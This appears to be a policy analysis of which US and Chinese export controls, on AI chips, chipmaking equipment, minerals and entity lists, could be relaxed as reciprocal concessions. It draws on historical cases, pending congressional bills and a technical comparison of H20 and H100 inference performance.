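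Exporters helped to discredit the incentive policy in this case, although Long expected them to keep such policies alive. Hughes and Loral had lobbied for the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to exporters, to take over satellite licensing from the State Department, and Clinton completed the transfer in 1996. In February 1998 he approved a waiver for another Loral satellite while the Justice Department was investigating the company. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party the year before. The New York Times published the story in April, and that autumn Congress voted to return satellite licensing to the State Department, before the Cox Committee finished its work.

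An AI chip would be harder to protect than a satellite, which stayed in China only until launch and could be watched by American guards during that time. Launches also gave Washington better leverage than chip sales would, because each launch needed a new licence and sanctions could immediately stop the next one. However, the satellite leak came from expert help, and a chip licence that covered only the hardware could also leave such help uncontrolled.

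### India, 2004 to 2011

The United States imposed sanctions on India after its 1998 nuclear tests. In the late 1990s, about a quarter of American exports to India, by value, needed a licence, according to ORF America's *Navigating Export Controls in U.S.-India Relations*. Washington lifted most of the sanctions within a few years but kept many Indian space, nuclear and defence organisations on the Entity List.

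In January 2004 the two governments announced the Next Steps in Strategic Partnership, a plan to cooperate on civilian space programmes, civilian nuclear power and high-technology trade. They designed it as a series of reciprocal steps, each building on the last, which is close to how Jervis recommended splitting up a large transaction.

India acted before the United States eased its export controls. By September 2004, India had taken measures to address American concerns about proliferation and to ensure that Indian buyers complied with US export controls, according to a joint statement released by the Embassy of India (2004). The United States then removed the headquarters of the Indian Space Research Organisation from the Entity List. It also made licences easier to get for equipment used outside the reactors at internationally inspected nuclear plants. It did not relax the rules for the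 laboratories of India's defence research organisation.

The two governments declared the plan complete in July 2005. The following month, the United States took six more Indian organisations off the list and dropped licence requirements for goods that it alone controlled for nuclear reasons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of License Requirements for Exports and Reexports to India of Items* (2005). The most sensitive organisations stayed on the list until January 2011, when the bureau removed nine space and defence bodies, including a weapons laboratory.

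By 2008 only 0.1% of American exports to India needed a licence, down from 25% in 1999, and officials were processing applications in 33 days instead of 52. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credits the liberalisation largely to the two countries' 2005 civilian nuclear agreement. The comparison makes the policy look a little better than it was, because 1999 was the year after India's nuclear tests, when sanctions were still in force. Even so, the easing continued for seven years, through a change of government in both countries.

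American officials worried that sensitive goods might pass through India to other countries, or from civilian buyers to India's weapons programmes. In return for eased controls, India adopted better laws and procedures. These suited the problem because they reduced that risk and American officials could see whether India had adopted them. India gained access to technology and eventually a place in the international export control system.

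China could only partly offer a similar return. It could promise to stop chips from being resold to a country such as Iran. But the main American worry is what the Chinese state itself would do with the chips, and a stricter Chinese export law would not help with that. The United States also wanted India to become more powerful, partly as a counterweight to China.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

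The best-known example of one side moving first comes from outside trade. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea. He also took American bombers off alert and challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the approach "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States would act whatever the Soviet Union did.

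The first step came the next morning, when bomber crews at an air base in North Dakota climbed into their planes and taxied them away from the alert area (Koch, 2012).

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, replied on 5 October, eight days after Bush's speech. He promised cuts in tactical weapons, took 503 long-range missiles off alert and announced a one-year halt to nuclear testing. He also said the Soviet Union would cut its strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 allowed by the START treaty signed that July. According to a summary in the diary of his adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, the programme went further than the American one. Bush announced more cuts on 28 January 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, responded the next day. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest reduction in so short a time.

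The exchange was very quick, and the National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) quotes a description of it as the "most spontaneous and dramatic reversal" of the arms race. It was also less risky than it looks, because Bush's proposals took up ideas that Gorbachev had put forward years earlier, which gave Bush good reason to expect a favourable answer.

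The Soviet Union gave up little in some parts of its response. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Analysis of Soviet President Gorbachev's Responses to President Bush's Initiatives* (1991) observed that the Soviets had quickly accepted several proposals with minimal effect on their strategic forces. *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, an intelligence paper from later that month posted by The Black Vault, noted that the 503 missiles included some that the Soviet Union had already deactivated.

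The cuts in tactical weapons were more substantial, but both governments wanted them. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and its smaller nuclear weapons were spread across republics that might soon be independent. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, write that one of Moscow's chief concerns was control over the weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, and that it accepted the cuts for much the same reasons that Washington proposed them. Bush's speech gave Gorbachev a reason to move quickly on cuts he already had cause to make.

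Small teams on both sides worked out the policy, which left little time for anyone to object. In Washington, the State Department was kept out until the last moment. No treaty or inspections backed the pledges. Each side could probably see whether the other's bombers had left their alert areas, but could not count the warheads the other had destroyed.

Bush opened with a large step, whereas Osgood advised starting small. He could do so because the United States kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and because part of the step was reversible. The navy stored many of the cruise missile warheads it had taken off its vessels, and the government did not decide to retire them until 2010.

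A chip sale is harder to reverse than Bush's cuts to US weapons. It would also add to China's computing power, whereas Bush's cuts gave the Soviet Union no new capability, even if it cheated. The closer parallel in technology policy would be for each side to hold back a new control or drop an old one it no longer finds useful.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did the states share a threat? | Was the return specified? | Could the other side check it? | Did domestic politics reverse it? |
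|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology for China, 1980s | Yes, the Soviet Union | No, apart from limits on use | Partly | Halted after Tiananmen, mostly not reversed |
| Satellites, 1990s | No | Yes, limits on missile exports | Poorly | Yes, Congress tightened licensing |
| India, 2004–2011 | Partly, over proliferation and China | Yes, step by step | Largely | No |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Yes, loss of control over Soviet weapons | Invited but not contracted for | Partly | No |

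Agreeing on a specific return did not guarantee success. The satellite policy had the clearest exchange of the four cases, a launch licence for a missile pledge, but it ended worst. The nuclear withdrawals got the fastest response even though no exchange had been agreed. In the three more successful cases, the United States either wanted the other side to have what it was offering or wanted to be rid of what it gave up. It wanted a stronger China in 1980 and a stronger India in 2004, and in 1991 it had less use for tactical nuclear weapons.

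Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially as the favourable conditions tended to occur together. India, for example, shared interests with the United States and offered something in return that was easy to check. The cases do suggest that easing a control works better at deepening cooperation that both governments already want than at creating it. This claim is less ambitious than Osgood's and fits Long's finding that incentives to China worked mainly by improving the conditions for cooperation.

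Exchanging AI chips for Chinese minerals would share the satellite policy's main weakness, because the United States would be supplying a rival it does not want to strengthen. Its one advantage would be that China's compliance would be easy to check. American officials had to rely on intelligence to learn whether China was selling missile parts to Pakistan, but managers at a car factory in Ohio know within weeks whether their magnets have arrived.

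Domestic politics would be at least as difficult. The satellite policy had run for ten years with the support of powerful exporters and three presidents from both parties. Yet Congress voted to tighten it within about six months of one newspaper story. A Chinese official who remembers this has reason to doubt how long any American licence for AI chips will last.

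## Which controls could each side relax?

The United States gave India more technology while keeping weapons laboratories on the Entity List, and it could be just as selective with China. Five tests help to compare the many controls each government could relax: how much the other side wants the change, how much it would add to the other side's military or AI capability, how easily it could be reversed, how easily the government relaxing the control could check where the goods go, and who has the legal power to act.

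The more valuable a controlled product is to the other side, the more it usually helps that side's military. Chinese companies want Nvidia's best chips because they are powerful, and American officials withhold them for the same reason. To make a concession without giving up much, a government needs to relax a control that burdens the other side more than it protects anyone.

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written in July 2025, separates "foundational" controls, which hold back China's own chip production, from "transactional" ones, which Washington uses to bargain. It isn't always clear which is which. Trump administration officials said that month that they had always meant the H20 restriction as a bargaining chip, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested the administration had lifted it in return for rare-earth magnets. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate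 weeks earlier that there would be no such trade.

### AI chips and their memory

US policy sorts AI chips roughly by performance. The H20 needs a licence despite its low total processing performance (TPP), and the H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, is now reviewed case by case. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. The Blackwell B200 performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, far above the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review.

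Washington could relax these limits one tier at a time, or license a fixed number of chips within a tier. Chinese AI companies would value chips from any tier, because China's factories cannot make enough AI chips. The H20 is mainly useful for inference, while faster chips would help more with training. American officials would struggle to track chips from any tier once they reached China.

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of this memory to China unless it is already attached to a processor. Huawei designs its own AI processors but needs this memory for each one, and the leading makers are South Korean and American. Relaxing the control would therefore help China build its own AI chips. An American official who hopes to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia should prefer to sell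 them finished chips. The control has also been less effective than it looks because, according to Rhodium Group, slow American rule-making gave China time to stockpile the memory.

### Chipmaking equipment and its servicing

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and their only maker, the Dutch company ASML, has never been allowed to ship them to China. The current dispute is mostly about an older type, the deep ultraviolet immersion machine, which Chinese manufacturers can use to make fairly advanced chips by exposing each wafer many times.

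A machine is worth far more to China than its price suggests, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose an immersion machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, and each wafer of AI processors needs 40 passes through it. In a year it can handle:

200 × 24 × 365 × 0.8 / 40 ≈ 35,000 wafers

At 20 working processors per wafer, that comes to about 700,000 processors a year. The machine accounts for only part of that output, because the factory needs many other tools, but a sale of that many chips would get prominent news coverage.

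Washington could relax its controls on servicing chipmaking equipment separately. The *MATCH Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on such equipment, defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote advice. ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron were still servicing machines that SMIC relied on in mid-2025, according to Rhodium Group. A government can stop this work at any time, after which the machines gradually become less productive. Service engineers can also see whether a machine is still where the supplier installed it. But better servicing directly raises China's output of advanced chips, so allowing it fails the test of military and AI benefit almost as badly as selling the machine.

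Washington also shares legal power over exports of chipmaking equipment with other governments. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets. Even if the United States relaxed its own rules, a Dutch machine would still need Dutch permission to leave the Netherlands.

### Design software, remote access and American workers

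Chip designers use specialised software to lay out and test circuits with billions of transistors, and American companies dominate the market. BIS restricted this software in late May 2025 and dropped the restrictions in July, though some Chinese customers could reach the software servers again by early June, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025). Rhodium Group classes this control as transactional. Few controls are so easy to switch off and on, but Beijing also learned from the episode that Washington could cut off the software again.

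Remote access lets a Chinese company use advanced chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without the chips entering China. The data centre's operator can see how much computing the customer uses and close the account the same day. The customer may hide behind a shell company, and it keeps any model it has already trained. Even so, renting computing power to China is much easier to reverse than selling it the chips. Beijing would probably value rented access less because it could not count on the service in a crisis.

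The law on remote access is less settled because export law developed around shipments of goods. Rhodium Group describes the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the chip controls to cloud services abroad. Washington also addressed the issue in the remote-access rule of November 2026.

The last of these controls applies to people. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they handle no American goods. BIS could let some of them return to work at Chinese factories. It could later withdraw that permission, but their Chinese colleagues would keep what they had learned. In the satellite case, the damaging leak came from this kind of expert help.

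### What can a government take back?

Once ASML delivers a machine to a factory in Shanghai, the factory owns it, and no American or Dutch court can order its return. The machine may print chips for decades, and Chinese toolmakers can take one apart to learn how it works. A government that regrets allowing the sale can only withhold spare parts and servicing.

Design software usually depends on a licence key that expires, and the program stops working unless the supplier renews the key. The government can therefore cut off a customer by telling the supplier not to renew it. The customer keeps its finished designs and may find a pirated copy, but loses updates and support.

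Chips fall between the two. Like a machine tool, a chip keeps working without its seller's help, but it cannot make more chips, and it loses value as better ones appear. If the speed of the best chips doubles every two years, a top chip sold to China will run at a quarter of the leading speed after four years. A mistaken chip sale therefore does most of its harm in the first few years, when that harm may matter most because of a crisis over Taiwan or a race to train a new model.

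Some members of Congress want exporters to track their chips. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a text from the House Rules Committee, suggests site audits, certification by American companies that keep control of the chips, or a check that estimates a chip's location from the signals it exchanges with a trusted server. Any of these would make a sale easier to verify but not easier to reverse, since they could show that a chip had gone to the wrong place but wouldn't disable it.

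### The Entity List and the affiliates rule

Washington can remove organisations from the Entity List one at a time, as it did with India. The size of the concession depends on which organisation it removes. Delisting a small trading company would do little for China or its army, while delisting Huawei would be one of the largest concessions available. The list is controlled by a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only unanimously, so one department can hold up a delisting unless the president steps in.

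The affiliates rule was broader. It added together the stakes of all listed owners to decide whether a company met its 50% threshold. A company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another came under the rule, because the combined stake was 55%. Such a company also took on the strictest restrictions that applied to any of its listed owners. The rule treated companies owned by organisations on a separate US list of military users, and by certain people under sanctions, the same way.

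The rule made exporters responsible for finding out who owned their customers. If an exporter knew that a customer had a listed shareholder but could not determine the size of the stake, it had to find out or apply for a licence. Even a large minority stake was a warning sign that called for further checks. These duties were hard to meet in China, where ownership records can be incomplete, and the rule covered many companies that had nothing to do with weapons.

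BIS could repeal the suspended rule without Congress. Repeal would be a more informative signal than extending the suspension again, because Washington would give up an easy way to put pressure on China. Repeal would also leave the subsidiary loophole open.

### China's controls on minerals and companies

China's Commerce Ministry could relax its mineral controls by approving applications faster or by issuing general licences that cover many shipments. This would help both American carmakers and American weapons manufacturers, so Beijing has its own security reasons to hesitate. Rare-earth magnets go into missiles and fighter jets as well as car motors, gallium into radar chips, and germanium into infrared sights. China could stop issuing licences at any time, but by then American buyers might have stockpiles that it could not recover.

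Easing its mineral export controls could even strengthen China's position, because a steady supply of cheap Chinese minerals makes it harder for new mines and refineries elsewhere to find investors. A hostile government might also want to keep its customers dependent, so American officials cannot easily tell whether a Chinese mineral licence is a sign of goodwill. Chinese officials have the same trouble with American chip licences.

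Beijing could also relax other measures without supplying anything of military use. One is the unreliable entity list, which lets it bar foreign companies from trading with or investing in China and refuse entry to their staff. Many of the American companies on the list are defence contractors with little Chinese business, so removing them would be mostly symbolic. Beijing could also close investigations of American firms, such as the antitrust case over Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Rhodium Group counts such cases among China's means of coercion. Closing a case would help the company, but regulators could open another, and Beijing can't easily offer to drop one without admitting that it wasn't only about competition.

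### China's draft controls on AI technology

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already published in open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

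If China dropped the draft list, it would be showing restraint by not adding a new control. Until the final list takes effect, however, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Ending that requirement would be a small loosening.

How much the United States would gain is unclear. American companies have the strongest models, and the exemption for published technology already covers much of what foreigners take from Chinese AI. If a restricted model left China, Beijing could never recall it, because anyone holding the weights can copy them. The draft may be more useful to Beijing as a concession in negotiations than as a working control.

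### Comparing the candidates

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Checking use" means how well the government relaxing the control can see what happens to the goods or services afterwards.

| US control | Value to China | Military or AI benefit | Reversal | Checking use | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20-class chips | Medium | Medium, mostly inference | Partial | Hard | BIS |
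| H200-class chips | High | High | Partial | Hard | BIS, perhaps soon with conditions from Congress |
| Blackwell-class chips | Very high | Very high | Partial | Hard | BIS, unless Congress forbids it |
| High-bandwidth memory | High | High | Poor | Hard | BIS |
| Chipmaking equipment | Very high | High and lasting | Very poor | Medium | BIS with Dutch and Japanese authorities |
| Servicing of equipment | High | High | Good | Medium | BIS with Dutch and Japanese authorities |
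| Design software | High | Medium to high | Good | Hard | BIS |
| Remote access | Medium | Medium to high | Very good | Medium | BIS, within unsettled law |
| Entity List entries | Varies by name | Varies by name | Medium | Varies by name | Interagency committee |
| Affiliates rule | Medium to high | Low to medium | Good | Hard | BIS |
| Work by US persons | Medium | Medium | Partial, know-how stays | Hard | BIS |

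| Chinese control | Value to the US | Military or AI benefit | Reversal | Checking use | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | High | Medium | Good, apart from stockpiles | Hard | Commerce Ministry |
| Gallium and germanium | Medium to high | Medium | Good, apart from stockpiles | Hard | Commerce Ministry |
| Unreliable entity list | Low to medium | Very low | Very good | Little to check | Commerce Ministry |
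| Investigations of US firms | Medium | Very low | Good | Little to check | The regulator concerned |
| Draft AI technology controls | Uncertain | Low to medium | Very poor once technology leaves | Hard | Commerce Ministry |

China can offer more small concessions that carry little security risk than the United States can. Nearly everything the United States could offer would help China's chip or AI industry, so Washington has to look for concessions it can withdraw. Easing controls on remote access and design software would therefore be a better first step than easing controls on hardware. The affiliates rule and the less sensitive Entity List entries are also fairly good options, although relaxing them would help Chinese AI companies much less than a shipment of H200s would.

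### How Congress limits a president's offers

Congress has constitutional power over foreign trade but has delegated much of its authority over exports to the president, so BIS can relax most US controls without a vote. A concession is therefore easy to grant but hard to guarantee, because Congress can take the authority back, as it did with satellites in 1998. By December 2026, it was close to doing so again for AI chips and chipmaking equipment, with support from both parties. Republicans sponsored the main bill on chip sales, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing President Donald Trump during his September meeting with Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

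That bill is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), that version would have required the Commerce Department to refuse all licences to sell China chips more powerful than the H200. For the H200 and similar chips, the department would have had to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress could have blocked the sale with a joint resolution. To stop Nvidia from designing new products just below the ban's threshold, the bill would also have made the department refuse licences for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that was fast enough to fall in the H200's class, and it would have cancelled existing licences for such chips.

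The review procedure comes from the law on arms sales. The president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale. Khawam thinks informal consultation matters more than these resolutions. The State Department generally doesn't proceed with a sale while a senior member of a relevant committee objects. If the same custom developed for chips, one committee chair could delay a shipment that the president had already promised Beijing.

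Senator Jim Banks got a different version into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026. According to his office, it would bar exports of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months. Before licensing less advanced ones, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the exports would not reduce American supply, break existing rules on users or help unauthorised people gain remote access. The department could not give blanket approvals.

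The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. The December text gives the Commerce Department a year to require proof, such as audits or location checks, that chips sold abroad have not been diverted. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that an earlier version would require ten more full-time staff at BIS and cost $12 million through 2031. That is very little for monitoring the worldwide chip trade, so exporters would have to do most of the checking.

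The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority. Under the version printed in the Congressional Record as *SA 3714* (2025), a company applying to sell an advanced chip to China would have had to certify that it had given Americans at least 15 business days to buy the chip on the same terms, and that it had no backlog of American orders. The bill also set a memory bandwidth threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second, so it would have covered the H20, whose bandwidth is about 4,000. The Senate passed the bill in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from that year's final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Banks's office says the January 2026 rule on the H200 adopted the bill's core principles.

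The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, gives allied countries 150 days to match American controls, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' tools. The December text also requires a licence for servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories, exempts factories in China that belong to non-Chinese companies, and expires after five years. The Dutch government objects strongly. *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill.

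As introduced in April, the MATCH Act would have let officials lift American controls on an ally's tools once the ally had adopted equivalent controls. It had no provision for lifting them in exchange for concessions from China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says the December version is softer but would still ban several critical tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

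As of 9 December 2026, none of the four bills was law. The day before, the House and Senate had released drafts of the annual defence bill, and the House could vote within days. The drafts had identical text for the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, but the GAIN AI Act was not among them. McGuire says the package would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access. Faisal (2026) points out in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A veto might not preserve the president's freedom to bargain, since Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill in January 2021.

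If the bill became law that month, the Blackwell ban would last until about June 2028, roughly seven months before Trump leaves office. Until then, the president could not deliver on an offer of Blackwell chips without a new law. He could still offer H200s, subject to any conditions in the bill, or repeal the affiliates rule. Beijing might find those smaller offers more believable, since it would have less reason to hold out for better chips.

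A president also cannot promise that Congress will show restraint. When the chip measures entered the defence bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). ASML has told Dutch members of parliament that the equipment curbs could provoke Chinese retaliation. China could tighten the same mineral controls that the White House had bargained to ease, in response to a law that the White House never asked for.

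## Why are inference chips singled out?

Advocates of selling AI chips to China often start with chips like the H20, which compute slowly but read their memory quickly. This combination is useful because language models depend on memory speed as well as computing speed, and the US thresholds of 2023 limited only computing speed.

### How a language model uses a chip

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user sends a prompt, the chip first processes all of its tokens together, a stage called prefill. The chip reads each of the model's weights from memory once and applies it to every token in the prompt, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) likens prefill to training and observes that computing speed often limits prefill.

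In the next stage, decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to read the model's weights again for every token. If it is serving a single user, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this at roughly one or two operations per byte. An advanced chip could do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so most of its computing power goes unused. Somala estimates in *Ban the H20* that chips use about 10% of their computing capacity while generating tokens, compared with 30–50% during training.

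This imbalance has grown. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit computing speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. A designer can therefore cut much of a modern chip's computing speed without slowing its answers to a single user.

### The H20's slow arithmetic and fast memory

Nvidia's earlier chips for China, the A800 and H800, computed almost as fast as the originals but had slower links to other chips. When the 2023 rule tightened the limits on computing speed, Nvidia made the H20, which computes much more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* lists 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H20 and 1,980 trillion for the H100. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80), reads it faster (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35) and has equally fast links to other chips.

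The effect on decode is easy to estimate. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, serving one user. The chip has to read 70 gigabytes for every token, so its top speed is its memory bandwidth divided by 70 gigabytes:

H20: 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

The H20 generates tokens about 19% faster than the H100, although the H100 computes nearly seven times as fast. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) gave a similar figure of over 20% when they first described the chip in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. Newer chips are faster than both, with the same calculation giving 69 tokens per second for the H200 and about 114 for the B200.

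The H100 is much better at prefill. An 8,000-token prompt needs about 1,120 trillion operations (2 × 70 billion × 8,000), which would take the H20 3.8 seconds and the H100 0.6 seconds. The H20 then generates each token about 3.4 milliseconds faster, so it finishes first only if the output is longer than about 950 tokens, roughly an eighth of the prompt's length. The H20 therefore suits reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, but is a poor choice for condensing a long document into a paragraph.

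### Serving many users at once

Companies usually group requests from several users, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the group. With one-byte weights, a group of N users needs 2N operations for each byte read. The H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read a byte (296 / 4.0), so its computing speed becomes the limit at about 37 users. The H100 can do about 590, so it reaches that point at about 300 users.

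| Users served together | H20, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 37 | 2,110 | 1,770 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 4,790 |
| 300 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

The H20's total output stops rising after 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. With 300 users, each gets about 7 tokens per second from the H20 and 47 from the H100. *SPAD* (2025), a design study for specialised inference chips, found that its proposed decode chips were also slower than simulated H100s when they served 256 requests together. The H20 therefore beats the H100 at inference only when it serves a small group of users.

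These calculations include only the model's weights. The chip also has to store and read a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in each conversation. On an H100, a 70-gigabyte model leaves 10 gigabytes free, so 300 users would get about 33 megabytes each, enough for a short paragraph in a typical model of this size. In practice, operators spread such a model over several chips, which then lose time exchanging data.

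The calculations also assume that chips reach their advertised speeds. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured decoding for a single user with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, and the H100 reached only 19–31% of the speed its bandwidth should allow. Much of the shortfall comes from small fixed delays in starting each piece of work. These delays should matter less with a larger model, which takes longer to read from memory, but they could still reduce a 19% advantage.

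Assuming that a model uses all its weights for every token also makes the H20 look worse than it is. Many recent models, including DeepSeek's, are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Different users' tokens need different weights, so the chip still has to read most of the model when serving a large group, but it does much less arithmetic per token. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) considers a model with 671 billion weights that uses 37 billion per token. Counting only the weights, the H20's computing speed becomes the limit at about 670 users instead of 37 users. Including the work of consulting 8,000 earlier tokens per user lowers this limit to about 225 users.

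Memory may run out before slow arithmetic becomes a problem. Liu calculated that 16 linked H20s, in one common arrangement, have room for only about 70 such users, so their slow arithmetic hardly matters. It would matter in another arrangement, which has room for about 644. Software can also favour the faster chip. Somala points out that a DeepSeek technique shrinks the key-value cache by more than 90%, which makes computing speed more important for short and medium-length conversations.

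### Chips built only for inference

The H20 is a training chip with most of its computing speed removed. Other companies have designed chips for inference from the start, and the best known is the language processing unit (LPU) from the American startup Groq. The LPU keeps the model's weights in memory on the processor, which is extremely fast but takes up a lot of space. According to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026), the first LPU has a bandwidth of 80 terabytes per second, 20 times the H20's, but holds only 230 megabytes. Just storing the 70-gigabyte model would take more than 300 LPUs.

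Ma and Patterson write that language models soon became too large for this kind of memory, and that Groq later had to add external memory. *Evaluating Inference Compute* describes a more recent solution, in which 2026 systems use one type of chip for prefill and another for decode. One such system pairs Nvidia's Rubin processors with Groq-based ones.

This division of labour matters for export policy because an imported decode chip could make up for a weakness in Chinese hardware. Huawei's Ascend 910C computes about five times as fast as the H20 at 16 bits, but its memory is slower, at 3.2 terabytes per second. A Chinese company might use Huawei chips for prefill and imported ones for decode, if it could get the software to work. Comparing only computing speeds would therefore understate how much the imported chips add.

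Being built for inference also does not exempt an LPU from US controls. The first version performs 188 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 3,000. That puts it in at least the lower tier of controlled chips, unless it covers more than 1,880 square millimetres, over twice the area of the largest conventional chips. An LPU would also far exceed the bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second for case-by-case review if officials counted memory inside the processor.

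Nvidia took over most of Groq's expertise in a deal announced on 24 December 2025, buying a non-exclusive licence to Groq's designs and hiring its chief executive and president. The price was $20 billion according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), or $17 billion according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Nvidia's Groq-based product, the Groq 3 LPX, entered full production in August 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*).

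Whether Nvidia plans to sell such chips in China is disputed. In March 2026, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Nvidia was preparing a version it could sell there. One source said the chips were neither downgraded nor made specifically for China. The source also said they could be adapted to work with other systems and would be available in May. Nvidia did not immediately comment.

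In August, the technology publication The Information reported that Nvidia would ship small quantities of an LPU designed for Chinese customers by the end of the year. Hwang (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, writes that the report cited two Nvidia employees, who said that some customers had already placed orders and that Nvidia had adjusted the product and its software to comply with US rules. Nvidia called the report incorrect and said it had no LPU sales in China and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026).

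The denial contradicts the August report but does not rule out the sale Reuters described in March, which involved a chip not made specifically for China. An American offer to license LPUs would therefore need Nvidia to be willing to sell them and the Chinese government to be willing to let companies buy them.

### The case for relaxing these chips first

Supporters of selling inference chips say the chips mostly serve civilians. The public benefits from AI through inference, since a trained model is no use to a doctor or a shopkeeper until a chip runs it. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the H20 is "not a military product or for government infrastructure", and that the Chinese government has never relied on American chips for its operations. But Nvidia earns money from the sales, and the H20's design does not stop an army from using it. The H20 is poorly suited to military work that uses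 scientific simulations, because it is 34 times slower than the H100 at the 64-bit arithmetic common in them.

The technical argument is that the H20 is less useful for training the most advanced models. On computing speed alone, a company would need about 67,000 H20s to replace 10,000 H100s. Gina Raimondo, President Joe Biden's commerce secretary, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China while the government held back the best ones (Becher, 2025, *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*). Even some senators who favour stricter controls have accepted a similar limit. Their SAFE Chips Act would have restricted Nvidia and its rival AMD to selling roughly H20-class chips until 2028, according to Tom's Hardware.

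Officials in the second Trump administration put more weight on market share. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that selling older chips would "deprive Huawei of having this giant market share". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" so that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips. Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market* attributes part of the appeal for buyers to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which over four million developers use worldwide. The commercial argument is serious, but selling chips to protect market share makes the sale a weaker signal of goodwill.

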